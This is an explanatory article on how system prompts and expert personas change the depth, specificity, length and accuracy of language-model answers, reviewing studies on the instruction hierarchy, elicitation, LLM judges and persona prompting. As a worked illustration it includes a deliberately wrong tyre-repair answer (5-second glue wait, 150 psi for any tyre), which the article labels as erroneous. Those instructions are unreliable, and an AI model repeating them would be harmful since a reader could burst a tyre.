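# How detailed system prompts change the depth, specificity and length of AI answers, and how the gain is measured

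## System prompts, elicitation and the four properties of an answer

A system prompt is standing text that a developer, a product or an evaluator places before the user's message to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It usually sets the model's role, tone and answer format. Many system prompts also demand detail, for example by telling the model to answer as an expert would, give numbered steps or write 500 words. People who write such prompts expect better answers. Evaluators, who test what models can do, also use them to find out how good a model's answers can get.

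It is hard to establish whether the answers get better, because "more detailed" covers several different changes. If a user asks "How do I fix a punctured bicycle tyre?", a system prompt that asks for detail might only make the answer longer. It might also add exact times and pressures, or the reasons behind each step. Any of these changes could make the answer less correct.

### How a system prompt reaches the model

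A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and adding it to the sequence. A model trained only on raw text continues whatever it receives. For example, it might follow a question about the capital of France with questions about Germany and Italy, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers therefore train the model further on examples formatted as conversations, in which questions get answers.

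A piece of code called the chat template turns the conversation into one flat sequence. It wraps each message in special marker tokens that identify the message's role (system, user or assistant). For the tyre question, the sequence might start with a marker that opens the system message, followed by the text "You are a bicycle mechanic. Give exact times and pressures" and a closing marker. The user's question comes next, between its own markers. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the text the model generates after it is the answer.

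The system prompt changes nothing inside the model. It changes what the model's predictions depend on. Write *s* for the system prompt, *u* for the user's message and *y*₁ to *y*_T for the tokens of the answer. The probability of the whole answer is then

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid s,u)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t \mid s,u,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The system prompt *s* appears in every factor, so a demand for exact pressures can affect the last sentence of the answer as much as the first. The answer's earlier tokens appear there too, so once an answer has opened with "1. Remove the wheel", a "2." becomes very likely, even without further influence from the system prompt.

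*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) finds that different model families use entirely different tokens to mark the same role. Some chat templates also insert their own system message, so a run can include a system prompt even when the evaluator leaves it out. According to *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Dream-7B's template adds "You are a helpful assistant" by default, while LLaDA-8B's adds nothing.

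### Why the system prompt outranks the user

The formula above treats the system prompt and the user's message alike, as tokens on the right-hand side of the bar. The system prompt's authority over the user comes from training, which teaches the model to treat text differently according to the role marker around it. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which system text outranks user text, user text outranks the output of tools such as search engines, and the labels stay fixed once training ends.

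OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, divides the top of this order further. System messages come only from OpenAI, and application developers write "developer" messages, which rank one level below. People commonly call both system prompts. OpenAI may also insert system messages that the developer never sees, which is another reason to be careful with the phrase "no system prompt".

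Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the ranking rule exactly. Start with the set of all possible answers, and go through the roles from the highest rank down. Each role's instructions allow some set of answers *C*ᵢ, and the running set *B* shrinks to fit if it can:

$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1}\cap C_i\neq\emptyset\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

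If the system prompt sets a limit of 100 words and the user asks about the tyre in French, the model can satisfy both by answering in French within the limit. If the user asks for 500 words instead, no answer can satisfy both, so under the rule the model disregards the requested length.

To teach this, Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The model produced several answers to a conversation with conflicting instructions, and a short Python program checked whether each answer obeyed the higher-ranked one. They kept the tasks easy, such as including a certain word, so that failures would reflect how the model handled the conflict and not how hard the task was. On a separate test of conflicts between system and user text, OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini followed the system text in 84% of cases before this training and 95% after it.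 For conflicts between system and developer text, the rate stayed at 86%. The training also lowered the model's win rate in ordinary chat against o1, an older OpenAI model, from 71% to 66%.

Other training sets include some cases without conflict. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), another model rewrote half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt. The model in training had to work out whether there was a conflict, and still help with the parts of the request that did not conflict. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues found in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA lacked conflicts in which two messages set different goals. Adding examples of these improved two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B-it, on tasks they had not trained on. Models therefore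 learn to prioritize the system prompt from training examples, and do so less reliably in the types of conflict those examples leave out.

Most demands for detail don't conflict with anything the user has said, so the ranking doesn't affect the answer. When a user asks about a tyre without mentioning length or depth, the system prompt affects the answer simply because it is in the context. The ranking matters when the user adds "keep it short" to a product whose system prompt demands long answers. OpenAI treats depth and format as defaults that developers and users can steer, but acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes.

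### Elicitation, and what a weak answer means

A model might answer the tyre question with "patch the hole and pump the tyre up". From this thin answer alone, an evaluator can't tell whether the model could do no better, or could have stated the glue's drying time and the right pressure if the request had called for them. The difference matters a great deal, because the first would be a limitation of the model and the second would mostly be a result of the request.

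Elicitation is the work done after training to get a model to show what it can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, lists prompts that encourage the model to break a task down, access to tools, and generating several answers to pick the best. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. That figure covers the whole range of techniques, so it is not a reasonable expectation for a system prompt alone. Under-elicitation means testing a model in a way that leaves its score below what it could reach.

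*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the government bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls for eliciting only the level of performance relevant to the question at hand, which may be that of typical everyday use rather than the maximum. It also warns that a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one.

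Measuring the effect of a system prompt requires a baseline for comparison, such as no system prompt, a neutral one or the product's default. The choice of baseline can change the result. The elicitation gain is the score under the tested prompt minus the score under the baseline, for the same model and tasks.

*Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) shows that changing only the instructions can change scores. The same 20 models wrote narratives under instructions at five levels of detail. Their average quality score rose from 3.70 with the least detailed instructions to 3.80 with moderately detailed ones, then fell to 3.64 with the most detailed. An automatic score based on word overlap rose from 0.298 to 0.348 over the first part of that range. The quality differences are small, and testing at only one level of detail would have missed them.

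Published research often overlooks this. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited thousands of papers that evaluate language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the model tested. Readers can then take a paper that tried one cheap model with one plain prompt as a finding about what AI cannot do. The audit did not re-run any of the evaluations, so it does not show how many of those conclusions would change.

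There is a limit to what a prompt can bring out. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates making already reachable behaviour more likely from extending what the model can reach. The paper is about training, but the distinction also applies to prompts. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so whatever it brings out was either already within reach or supplied by the prompt. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that an evaluator can get 100% accuracy by putting the correct answer into the prompt, but learns nothing about the model from it. Likewise, a system prompt that includes the drying time of the glue is a poor test of whether the model knows it.

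### Four answers to one question

Here are four possible answers to the tyre question. The third contains deliberate errors and nobody should follow it.

- Long but vague: "Fixing a puncture is quite manageable once you know how. First, take the wheel off and get the inner tube out, being careful not to damage anything. Then find where the air is escaping, which can take a little patience, and deal with the hole using a suitable repair kit, following its directions. Give everything enough time to set, since rushing this part tends to cause problems. Finally, put it all back together, pump the tyre up to the right level and check that everything seems fine before you ride."
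- Short but specific: "Pull the tube out of the tyre and pump it up to find the hole. Sand a 3 cm circle around it, spread vulcanising glue, wait 5 minutes and press a patch on for 1 minute. Refit, then inflate to the pressure printed on the sidewall."
- Specific but wrong: "Pull the tube out of the tyre and pump it up to find the hole. Sand a 3 cm circle around it, spread vulcanising glue, wait 5 seconds and press a patch on for 1 minute. Refit, then inflate any tyre to 150 psi."
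- Deep but hard to follow: "Because vulcanising glue bonds only once its solvent has evaporated, a patch pressed on early peels off, though sanding (which exposes fresh rubber) must come before that, and after finding the hole, unless the cut is near the valve, where patches rarely seal and a new tube is better. A thorn left in the tyre will pierce the tube again, so feel inside first. Two holes side by side usually mean a pinch from low pressure."

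Length is the number of words or tokens in the visible answer, and it is the easiest property to measure. Words are the better unit for comparing models because models split text into tokens differently.

Specificity is how exactly an answer states its particulars, such as quantities, times, names and settings. The usual measure is the number of particulars, often divided by the number of words. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) applies this ratio to company earnings calls, using seven categories: people, organisations, places, dates, percentages, sums of money and durations. The categories have to fit the subject. In the short tyre answer, that list would count the 5 minutes and the 1 minute but miss the 3 cm, the kind of glue and the tyre pressure. A better list for repairs would be measured quantities, times, named materials and exact settings.

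Even a clear counting rule has to be applied reliably. Boustanifar and Mansouri gave the counting rule to seven language models from different companies, and the models' rankings of the same calls had an average correlation of only 0.23. Their rankings for sentiment, a much looser concept, had an average correlation of 0.85. The calls averaged about 3,900 words and the seven were low-cost models, so counting five particulars in a 46-word answer should be more reliable. Newer models disagreed less, but they still disagreed. Where the categories are plain enough, a simple program or a person is a safer counter.

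Depth is how far an answer goes into causes, conditions and exceptions. Word count doesn't measure this, so evaluators use a person or an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' answers. The judge receives the question, the answer and some marking guidance, and writes a grade. The guidance is often a rubric, a list of criteria that can be yes/no questions, ordered levels or unordered categories (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026, *Autorubric*). For the tyre question, four yes/no criteria would be enough: whether the answer explains why the glue must dry, tells the reader to look for whatever made the hole, names a case where a patch will not hold, and distinguishes a pinch puncture from a thorn puncture.

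AI judges' grades need to be checked against human grades. At the AI Security Institute, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen have a judge mark answers as correct, partly correct, incorrect or missing. Experts typically grade 50 answers from each new system for comparison. On the finished question sets, agreement usually reaches 0.75 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect. Longer answers are harder to grade. In *Long-Form Tasks*, their colleagues Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink had models write full laboratory instructions, for instance for making a petunia resistant to a pesticide, and had a judge score each set from 0 to 10. Human experts then reviewed a small sample of the answers that the judge had passed as workable, and marked down more than 70% of them. A common reason was lack of specificity. The rubric required the answer to name a particular piece of carrier DNA, but the judge tended to accept a generic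 mention. Judges also tend to prefer answers because they are longer, which is known as length bias.

Correctness, for an answer of several sentences, is usually a share. An evaluator splits the answer into separate factual claims and checks each against evidence. The share that evidence supports is the answer's factual precision:

$$\text{factual precision}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{correct}(a_i)$$

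Here *n* is the number of claims, and correct(*a*ᵢ) is 1 if evidence supports claim *a*ᵢ and 0 if not. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) report the share of unsupported claims as "risk". They automated the checking with a language model that searches Wikipedia, and compared its results with 500 claims labelled by hand. About 92% of the claims it marked as supported were supported, and it found about 90% of all the supported claims. A true claim still counts as unsupported if the model finds no evidence for it, which is harsh on practical know-how that encyclopedias don't record.

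An instruction such as "wait 5 minutes" can count as a claim that waiting 5 minutes is the right thing to do. With instructions counted as claims, the four answers score as follows.

| Answer | Length (words) | Specificity (particulars; per 100 words) | Depth (criteria met, of 4) | Correctness (supported claims) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long but vague | 90 | 0; 0 | 0 | 13 of 13 |
| Short but specific | 46 | 5; 10.9 | 0 | 8 of 8 |
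| Specific but wrong | 44 | 5; 11.4 | 0 | 6 of 8 |
| Deep but hard to follow | 76 | 2; 2.6 | 4 | 10 of 10 |

Some of these numbers are debatable. For example, the last answer has two particulars, the vulcanising glue and the "two holes", but a stricter counter would leave out the holes.

The wrong answer has the highest rate of particulars in the table. The count of particulars is the same whether an answer says 5 minutes or 5 seconds, and a reader who doesn't already know how to mend a tyre probably can't tell which is right. The answer's factual precision of 75% also makes it look better than it is, because an average over claims hides a critical failure, a fault that stops a procedure from reaching its goal. Here, one error stops the patch from holding and the other can burst the tyre.

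The vague answer gets full marks for correctness because "the right level" can hardly be wrong. Goren and colleagues apply the same principle by replacing claims a model is unsure of with less specific ones, such as a year instead of an exact date. Across five models, this worked better than deleting the doubtful claims. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) also found that accuracy on 4,289 factual questions rose step by step as the answers became more general. Neither paper tested system prompts that demand exact details, but such prompts could reduce accuracy because each added detail is one more thing that can be wrong.

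Factual precision also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. The short, specific answer scores 8 of 8 even though it doesn't mention checking the tyre for the thorn, which will puncture the mended tube on the next ride if it is left there.

The deep answer does well in the table, but it would be hard to follow while changing a wheel, and none of the four properties covers ease of following. People seem to care about this a lot. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) scored pairs of long answers on nine qualities and fitted a simple statistical model to predict which answer people preferred. Coherence had the largest weight, 0.59, followed by completeness at 0.41, while specificity and factuality had only about 0.04 and 0.05. The exact weights are not very reliable, because the model predicted the preferred answer only 68% of the time and its inputs came from fairly crude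 automatic tools. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that a preference vote is a bad substitute for a fact-check. Jahan and colleagues also define specificity as "precision and depth" together, which is common but would blur the difference between the second and fourth tyre answers.

### Expertise, steps and length as separate demands

A typical detailed system prompt combines several requests, as in "You are an experienced bicycle mechanic. Explain in numbered steps, in about 300 words." The first sentence is an expert persona, text that tells the model it is a specialist, and it doesn't specify a form. The request for steps sets the form and will probably also lengthen the answer. The word count sets the length but not the content, which could be exact pressures or padding such as "being careful not to damage anything." If the answer under this prompt has five more specific details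 than the baseline answer, we can't tell which request produced them without tests that change one request at a time.

Many current models generate hidden reasoning before the visible answer. OpenAI's Model Spec describes this reasoning as a message that guides the final answer and that users and developers do not see, except perhaps in summary. A 46-word tyre answer may follow no hidden text or thousands of tokens of it. The instruction "Answer in 50 words" applies only to the visible answer. The amount of hidden reasoning depends largely on a separate setting, often called reasoning effort, and the International Network notes that more effort generally improves performance at a higher cost.

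Hidden reasoning and visible text can substitute for each other, which complicates the older evidence. A model without hidden reasoning can work through a problem only in its visible answer, so a word limit may also limit its working. For this reason, OpenAI once used the Model Spec to instruct models to show their work before stating the answer to a hard calculation. It says that its current models learn to do so through reinforcement learning. Results on prompts and length may therefore differ for the same model with reasoning on and off. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclose which setting they tested.

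## Asking for expert-level answers

The usual way to ask a model for an expert-level answer is to tell it that it is an expert, as in "You are an experienced bicycle mechanic." Prompting guides recommended this within months of ChatGPT's release. Researchers have since tested it repeatedly, with seemingly contradictory results. Much of the disagreement goes away if evaluators score accuracy, depth and clarity separately, and if they distinguish the effect of the expert role from that of the other instructions that tend to come with it.

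### Why an expert persona should work

The argument for expert personas is roughly that a model's training text includes writing by bicycle mechanics and by people who have never mended a tyre, so naming a mechanic makes the output more like what mechanics write. Because mechanics give better answers about tyres, the output should improve.

As a simplification, suppose the model first guesses what kind of writer *w* is answering, and then writes as that writer would:

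$$P(y \mid s,u)=\sum_{w}P(w \mid s,u)\,P(y \mid w,u)$$

A persona in the system prompt *s* can raise the weight on expert writers, *P*(expert | *s*, *u*), but not change what the model can write as an expert, *P*(*y* | expert, *u*). Real models don't contain a list of writers, but the formula helps show two ways the argument could fail even if the training text is full of expert writing. The question and the developer's training may already have put most of the weight on knowledgeable writers, which leaves the persona little to add. Or the model may have learned much more about how experts sound than about what they know.

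The training text contains expert writing, but not everything that experts know, and models don't retain all of it. In *mimeo*, Kassis (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 about obscure positions that four named experts had taken in public. Working from memory, the model got at most 10 of 20 questions right, with or without a persona. It never attributed a wrong position to the expert without a persona, but did so in one to three answers with a one-line persona, and in three or four with a longer profile that a model had written from memory. These counts are too small to be significant, though all four AI graders found the same pattern. The personas were also specific people, so the result applies only loosely to generic ones such as "an experienced mechanic". Still, it is what one would expect if the persona made the model more willing to answer without adding to its knowledge.

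### Does naming an expert shift the output?

It does, and there is some evidence about how. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, compared four prompts for each pair of persona and task: one with neither, one with only the persona, one with only the task and one with both. Write Δ for the change in the model's internal state relative to the prompt with neither. Then the interaction between persona *X* and task *Y* is

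$$\text{Inter}=\Delta_{XY}-\Delta_X-\Delta_Y$$

Around the start of the answer, the persona and the task together changed the model's state by about the sum of their separate effects. When Xu replaced the real state with this sum, the output hardly changed. However, inserting the same sum into a prompt without the persona's text reproduced only a small part of the persona's effect. So the model keeps drawing on the persona's text while it writes, rather than relying only on the initial change to its state.

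Asking for expert-level work seems to change mainly the vocabulary and voice of the visible answer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. Each prompt ended by telling the model that it was either "world-class" or "skilled" at the task. Leaving out ties, a panel of three LLM judges preferred the "world-class" version in 61.2% of pairs. The rate was 74.4% for essays but about 55% for failure reports and translations, which is not clearly different from chance.

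Zhou and Ackerman also compared the texts, and found that the frequency of rare words was the only feature that both changed noticeably and correlated with the judges' preferences. The "world-class" essays had about seven more rare words per 1,000. The researchers think many smaller changes added up to the rest of the effect, which is plausible but hard to confirm. Both prompts claimed expertise, so this comparison doesn't show whether either was better than no persona.

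The shift also gets weaker when the request comes with more background material. When Kassis gave Claude Sonnet 5 short, open requests for advice, LLM judges identified the expert it was imitating far more often than chance. Adding about 7,000 characters of background material to the same requests lowered the judges' success rate by 20 percentage points for one-line personas. A persona at the top of a long system prompt full of product documentation may therefore have less effect than the same persona in a short test.

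### Does the shift make answers more accurate?

In an early large test, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024) tried 162 personas on 2,410 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. Of these, 112 personas were occupations and the rest were social roles such as mother or friend. The models came from four open families: FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. No persona significantly improved the answers compared with asking the question alone, and some made them worse. Personas from the same field as the question did only slightly better than other personas.

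Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy rose significantly when they picked the best of 162 personas for each question after seeing the results. But with 162 attempts at a question that has four options, some persona will often be right by luck. In practice, the persona has to be chosen in advance, and the methods they tried for this, including trained classifiers, often did no better than picking at random. The models they tested are now several generations old, and a multiple-choice answer has no room for depth. The result is mainly of historical interest, as a reason to doubt that a job title adds knowledge.

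Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, started by asking what a persona ought to do. If *M*(*p*, *T*) is a model's accuracy on task *T* under persona *p*, and ∅ stands for no persona, the persona's advantage is

$$\text{Adv}(p,T)=M(p,T)-M(\varnothing,T)$$

This is the elicitation gain with "no persona" as the baseline. For an expert in the right field, it should be zero or more. For details that have nothing to do with the task, such as a name or a favourite colour, it should be zero. They measured the latter by the worst case in a set *I* of irrelevant personas:

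$$\text{Rob}(I,T)=\min_{p\in I}\text{Adv}(p,T)$$

One study tested nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas usually made no significant difference to accuracy. Depending on the model and the style of persona, they significantly lowered it in 0% to 22% of tasks. Llama-3.1-70B did best with fairly specialized personas, which raised its accuracy in 37% of tasks and lowered it in none. Very narrow personas lowered Gemma-2-27B's accuracy in 22% of tasks and raised it in half as many.

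Irrelevant details lowered accuracy more than expert personas raised it. Adding a sentence such as "Your favorite color is green" or giving the model a name lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. Because the measure takes the worst result from six colours or twelve names, chance alone would make it somewhat negative, but a drop of that size is much too large to be chance. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant attributes, or having it answer first without the persona and then revise, helped only the models with at least 70 billion parameters. On this evidence, a product team that gives its mechanic persona a name and a backstory risks lowering its accuracy, at least with models of that generation.

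More specialized personas did slightly better, with accuracy rising by about 0.8 points at each step from a broad expert ("math") to a focused one ("real analysis") to a niche one ("properties of the ceiling function"). However, a model wrote these personas after reading each question, so mentioning the ceiling function also gives the answering model a hint about the question's topic. Some of the gain may come from this hint rather than from the claim to expertise.

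The strongest evidence that expert personas improve accuracy comes from *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026), in which Khan, Nguyen and colleagues report gains of up to 44 percentage points across 20 models. Their main prompt tells the model that it is an expert in some role and should use that expertise to think step by step. They compare this with the plain question and with the question followed by "Let's think step by step."

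The 44-point gain probably overstates the effect of the expert role. It comes from Gemma 3 12B on algebra problems with five options, where accuracy rose from 23.2% with "Let's think step by step" to 67.3% with an expert role. Guessing would give 20%. The same model got more than 85% on a different set of maths problems without any role, so a score near chance on algebra is hard to believe. More likely, the scoring program, which looked for the first text in the format of an answer, often misread the baseline's output. GPT-4.1, the strongest model tested, scored 80.3% on the same algebra problems with the plain question and 82.7% with the role.

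Other results were mixed. On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that need common sense and several steps of reasoning, the role raised GPT-4.1's score from 87.2%, its better baseline, to 94.4%, but lowered the score of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, from 73.2% to 40.0%. Khan and colleagues chose GPT-4.1's role by trying eight roles on the same benchmarks with GPT-4o mini, which may slightly favour the role. A role can change a particular model's score on a particular test a lot, but a user has no good way to tell in advance whether it will help or hurt.

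### Better form, worse recall

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) suggest in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that the results are mixed because personas improve the form of an answer but impair the recall of facts. They tested six small open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and two models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. They wrote each persona at three lengths. For the mathematician, the shortest version is "You are a mathematician", and the longest describes the mathematician's skills and habits in about 150 tokens.

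On MMLU, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the minimal one and 66.3% with the long one. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended tasks on which an LLM judge scores the answers from 1 to 10, long personas raised the score by 0.65 for extracting information from a text, 0.60 for science and technology questions and 0.40 for reasoning. They lowered it by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for humanities and 0.10 for maths.

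Two of their examples show the difference. When asked to draft an email requesting feedback on a financial report, Qwen without a persona wrote a short, generic note. With a professional writer persona, it added a subject line and listed three aspects of the report for the supervisor to comment on, and its score rose from 7 to 9. When asked for the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice, Mistral without a persona correctly answered 35/36. With a mathematician persona, it added 3 and 6 and wrongly concluded that nine outcomes total less than 3.

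Hu and colleagues suggest a possible explanation, which is that models learn different abilities at different stages of training. A model learns facts and much of its reasoning in pretraining, from raw text, and learns tone, format and instruction-following in later training. A persona acts like an instruction, so it strengthens what the model learned later, which may interfere with recall. A longer persona gives the model more description to match, so it should improve form more and disrupt recall more. Their experiments measure scores, not what happens inside the models.

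Average MMLU accuracy fell in all five models with separate published results, so the direction of the effect is fairly solid. Its size is much less certain, because the loss ranged from 1.4 points for Mistral to 22.1 for Llama. Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, rather than having it write an answer. A persona could disrupt these probabilities without affecting what the model would write.

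Llama's results suggest that something like this happened. Its accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is worse than guessing, and poorer recall alone should not cause that. The persona for those questions was also a generic "helpful assistant" rather than a social scientist. In the separate results for Qwen, accuracy stayed exactly at the baseline with the matching science and humanities personas, and the whole loss came from the two subject groups that got the generic persona. (Elsewhere, the paper reports losses in all four groups.) These numbers are weak evidence that an expert persona impairs a model's recall, and better evidence that adding any role description can disturb a small model's answers.

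Personas don't always improve form either. On MT-Bench's extraction questions, a matching persona raised Llama's score by 1.65 but lowered Mistral's by 2.73. Mistral's scores fell in all eight categories, including writing, though each category has only ten questions.

In Llama, whose training puts more emphasis on system prompts, a persona helped more and harmed less in the system prompt than in the user's message. Placement made little difference for Qwen and Mixtral. Models whose training put more emphasis on following instructions of this kind tended to have larger MMLU losses, which fits the explanation that a persona works by triggering instruction-following.

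The two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs behaved differently. Personas on any subject tended to raise their scores in reasoning, coding and science, and random personas did as well on average as matching ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that the extra text, rather than the expertise it described, led to longer or better reasoning.

Personas seem to help with some tasks and hurt others, so Hu and colleagues built PRISM, a system that uses them selectively. The model writes practice questions and answers each with and without a persona. It then compares the two answers in both orders and keeps the persona's answer only if it prefers that answer both times. Further training teaches an add-on to write such answers without the persona's text, and a small switch decides for each question whether to use the add-on. In Qwen2.5-7B, the switch used the add-on for about 6% of MMLU questions.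 MMLU accuracy stayed at the baseline of 71.7%, and the average MT-Bench score rose from 7.56 to 7.76. The gain is small, but it suggests that predicting whether a type of task calls for a persona is easier than predicting which persona suits a particular question, which Zheng and colleagues found difficult.

### More depth, less clarity

Multiple-choice tests can't show whether a persona improves an explanation. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, used 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each question under four conditions:

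- a neutral instruction with no role
- a short expert role, such as "You are an experienced cardiologist"
- a fuller role description, which a program picked from a library of 38 by how similar its text was to the question
- a fuller role description from the same library, which Google's Gemini Flash picked from a shortlist of the most similar ones

Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being told which condition had produced them. Five of the columns below show Xiao and colleagues' results on those qualities, and the last shows their overall average.

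| Condition | Depth | Clarity | Accuracy | Relevance | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.638 | 4.896 | 4.054 | 4.749 | 4.693 | 4.390 |
| Short expert role | 3.823 | 4.716 | 4.052 | 4.728 | 4.626 | 4.373 |
| Fuller role, picked by similarity | 3.896 | 4.514 | 3.986 | 4.725 | 4.780 | 4.349 |
| Fuller role, picked by Gemini Flash | 3.923 | 4.550 | 4.005 | 4.780 | 4.809 | 4.382 |

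The best-chosen roles raised depth from 3.638 to 3.923 but lowered clarity from 4.896 to 4.550, so the overall score barely changed. Answers under the fuller roles were longer and had more caveats, specialist terms and background. They were more like the tyre answer that explained how vulcanising glue bonds but was hard to follow while changing a wheel.

Accuracy was almost the same with the short role as with no role, and only about 0.05 lower with the fuller, well-chosen role. By this judge's scores, the deeper answers were no more accurate.

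Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the question. Xiao and colleagues separated requests for advice, such as whether to worry about three days of chest pain, from requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation. On the 850 advisory questions, the best-chosen roles scored 4.403 overall and the baseline scored 4.376. On the 284 conceptual questions, the roles scored 4.319 and the baseline scored 4.435. The loss on explanations was about four times the gain on advice, although both are small on a five-point scale. By subject, the best-chosen roles scored higher in medicine and psychology, and the baseline scored higher in the other four. A plausible reason is that caution and professional framing are part of a good answer to someone with chest pain but detract from an explanation of inflation.

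These results come from one small, fairly old answering model and one judge. The questions were synthetic, and no humans scored the answers. Length bias could have inflated the depth scores, but the judge marked the same answers down for clarity, so it wasn't simply rewarding length.

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) more recently found a similar pattern. It took tasks from real role-play conversations and ran each one with and without the assigned persona, keeping everything else the same. The personas improved expert reasoning, the organisation of procedures and the professional tone, but they also led models to add details that nothing in the task supported and to break explicit constraints. Unsupported details are a particular problem for anyone who wants specific answers, because they can make an answer sound more expert even when they are wrong. For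 example, a mechanic persona might lead a model to state an exact but incorrect tyre pressure.

### Claiming a role and demanding content

If a prompt contains only the persona "You are an experienced bicycle mechanic", the model has to infer that a mechanic would mention the glue's drying time. An instruction such as "State the drying time and the pressure, explain why the glue must dry, and name the common mistakes" specifies what the answer must contain, so the model doesn't have to infer it and an evaluator can check whether the model complied.

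Most tests of personas mix a claim of expertise with instructions about how to work. Hu and colleagues' minimal mathematician is a pure claim, but their long one is also told to double-check every arithmetic operation and watch for sign errors. When the long persona does better or worse than the minimal one, either the length or the instructions could be responsible. Xiao and colleagues wrote their role library to encourage professional terminology, so it isn't surprising that the answers became harder to read. Their short role, which is closer to a pure claim, raised depth by 0.185 and lowered clarity by 0.180. The best-chosen fuller role raised depth by another 0.100 but lowered clarity by another 0.166. Much of the lost clarity may therefore come from asking for specialist language, which a prompt writer can easily avoid.

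*SCRIBE* (2026) comes close to separating the two. Models rated how strongly words are associated with properties, and the experiment removed one part of the prompt at a time. Results got worse when the prompt gave only a property's name instead of its definition. Removing the sentence that called the model an expert also made results worse, but by less. That sentence also restated the task, though, because it called the model an expert in rating how words relate to semantic properties.

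Zhou and Ackerman tested a demand for better work with no claim of expertise. When they added a passage stressing the importance of the competition and the need to perform well, judges preferred the result in 76.8% of pairs, compared with 61.2% for "world-class" over "skilled". The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the effort test compared a demand with no demand, while the role test compared a strong claim with a weaker one. The demand for effort also changed more of the text. The failure reports became more specific about the impact of the failure and more concrete about what to do next. They also grew by about 66 words, which may have contributed to the judges' preference. The added passage asked for effort without specifying any content, so the test supports demanding content only indirectly.

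*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, checking how often models met each one with and without being told. The models often guessed unstated requirements, but inconsistently, and their performance on these was more likely to get worse when the developer updated the model. So an answer prompted with a mechanic persona might include the drying time today but omit it after the next update. Stating every requirement in one prompt also hurt performance, much as the most detailed instructions did in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, so it is better to ask for only the few things that matter most.

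A prompt can also supply expert knowledge itself. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) gave GPT-5.6-Terra, a recent OpenAI model, 40 tasks in which it had to prove a mathematical claim through exchanges with a checker. The model passed 9 with the basic prompt and 9 with prompts that suggested a general direction, such as looking for an invariant (a quantity that stays the same). It passed 22 with prompts that explained how the problem was constructed and set out a strategy. Those prompts gave the model the prompt writer's expert knowledge, not just a job title. This can be very useful to a user, but an evaluator can't tell from the 13 extra passes what the model could have done unaided.

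Nobody appears to have published an experiment measuring how much the expert role and the demand for specific content each contribute to an ordinary explanation. Such an experiment could use Xu's four-way comparison but score the answers instead of examining internal states. The four conditions would be: no special instructions, only "You are an experienced bicycle mechanic", only the demand for times, pressures, reasons and mistakes, and both together. Existing results tentatively suggest that the demand for content matters more. It can produce the specific details that users want from an expert, without necessarily adding jargon. However, it may also lead a model to make up a tire pressure when it can't supply the right one.

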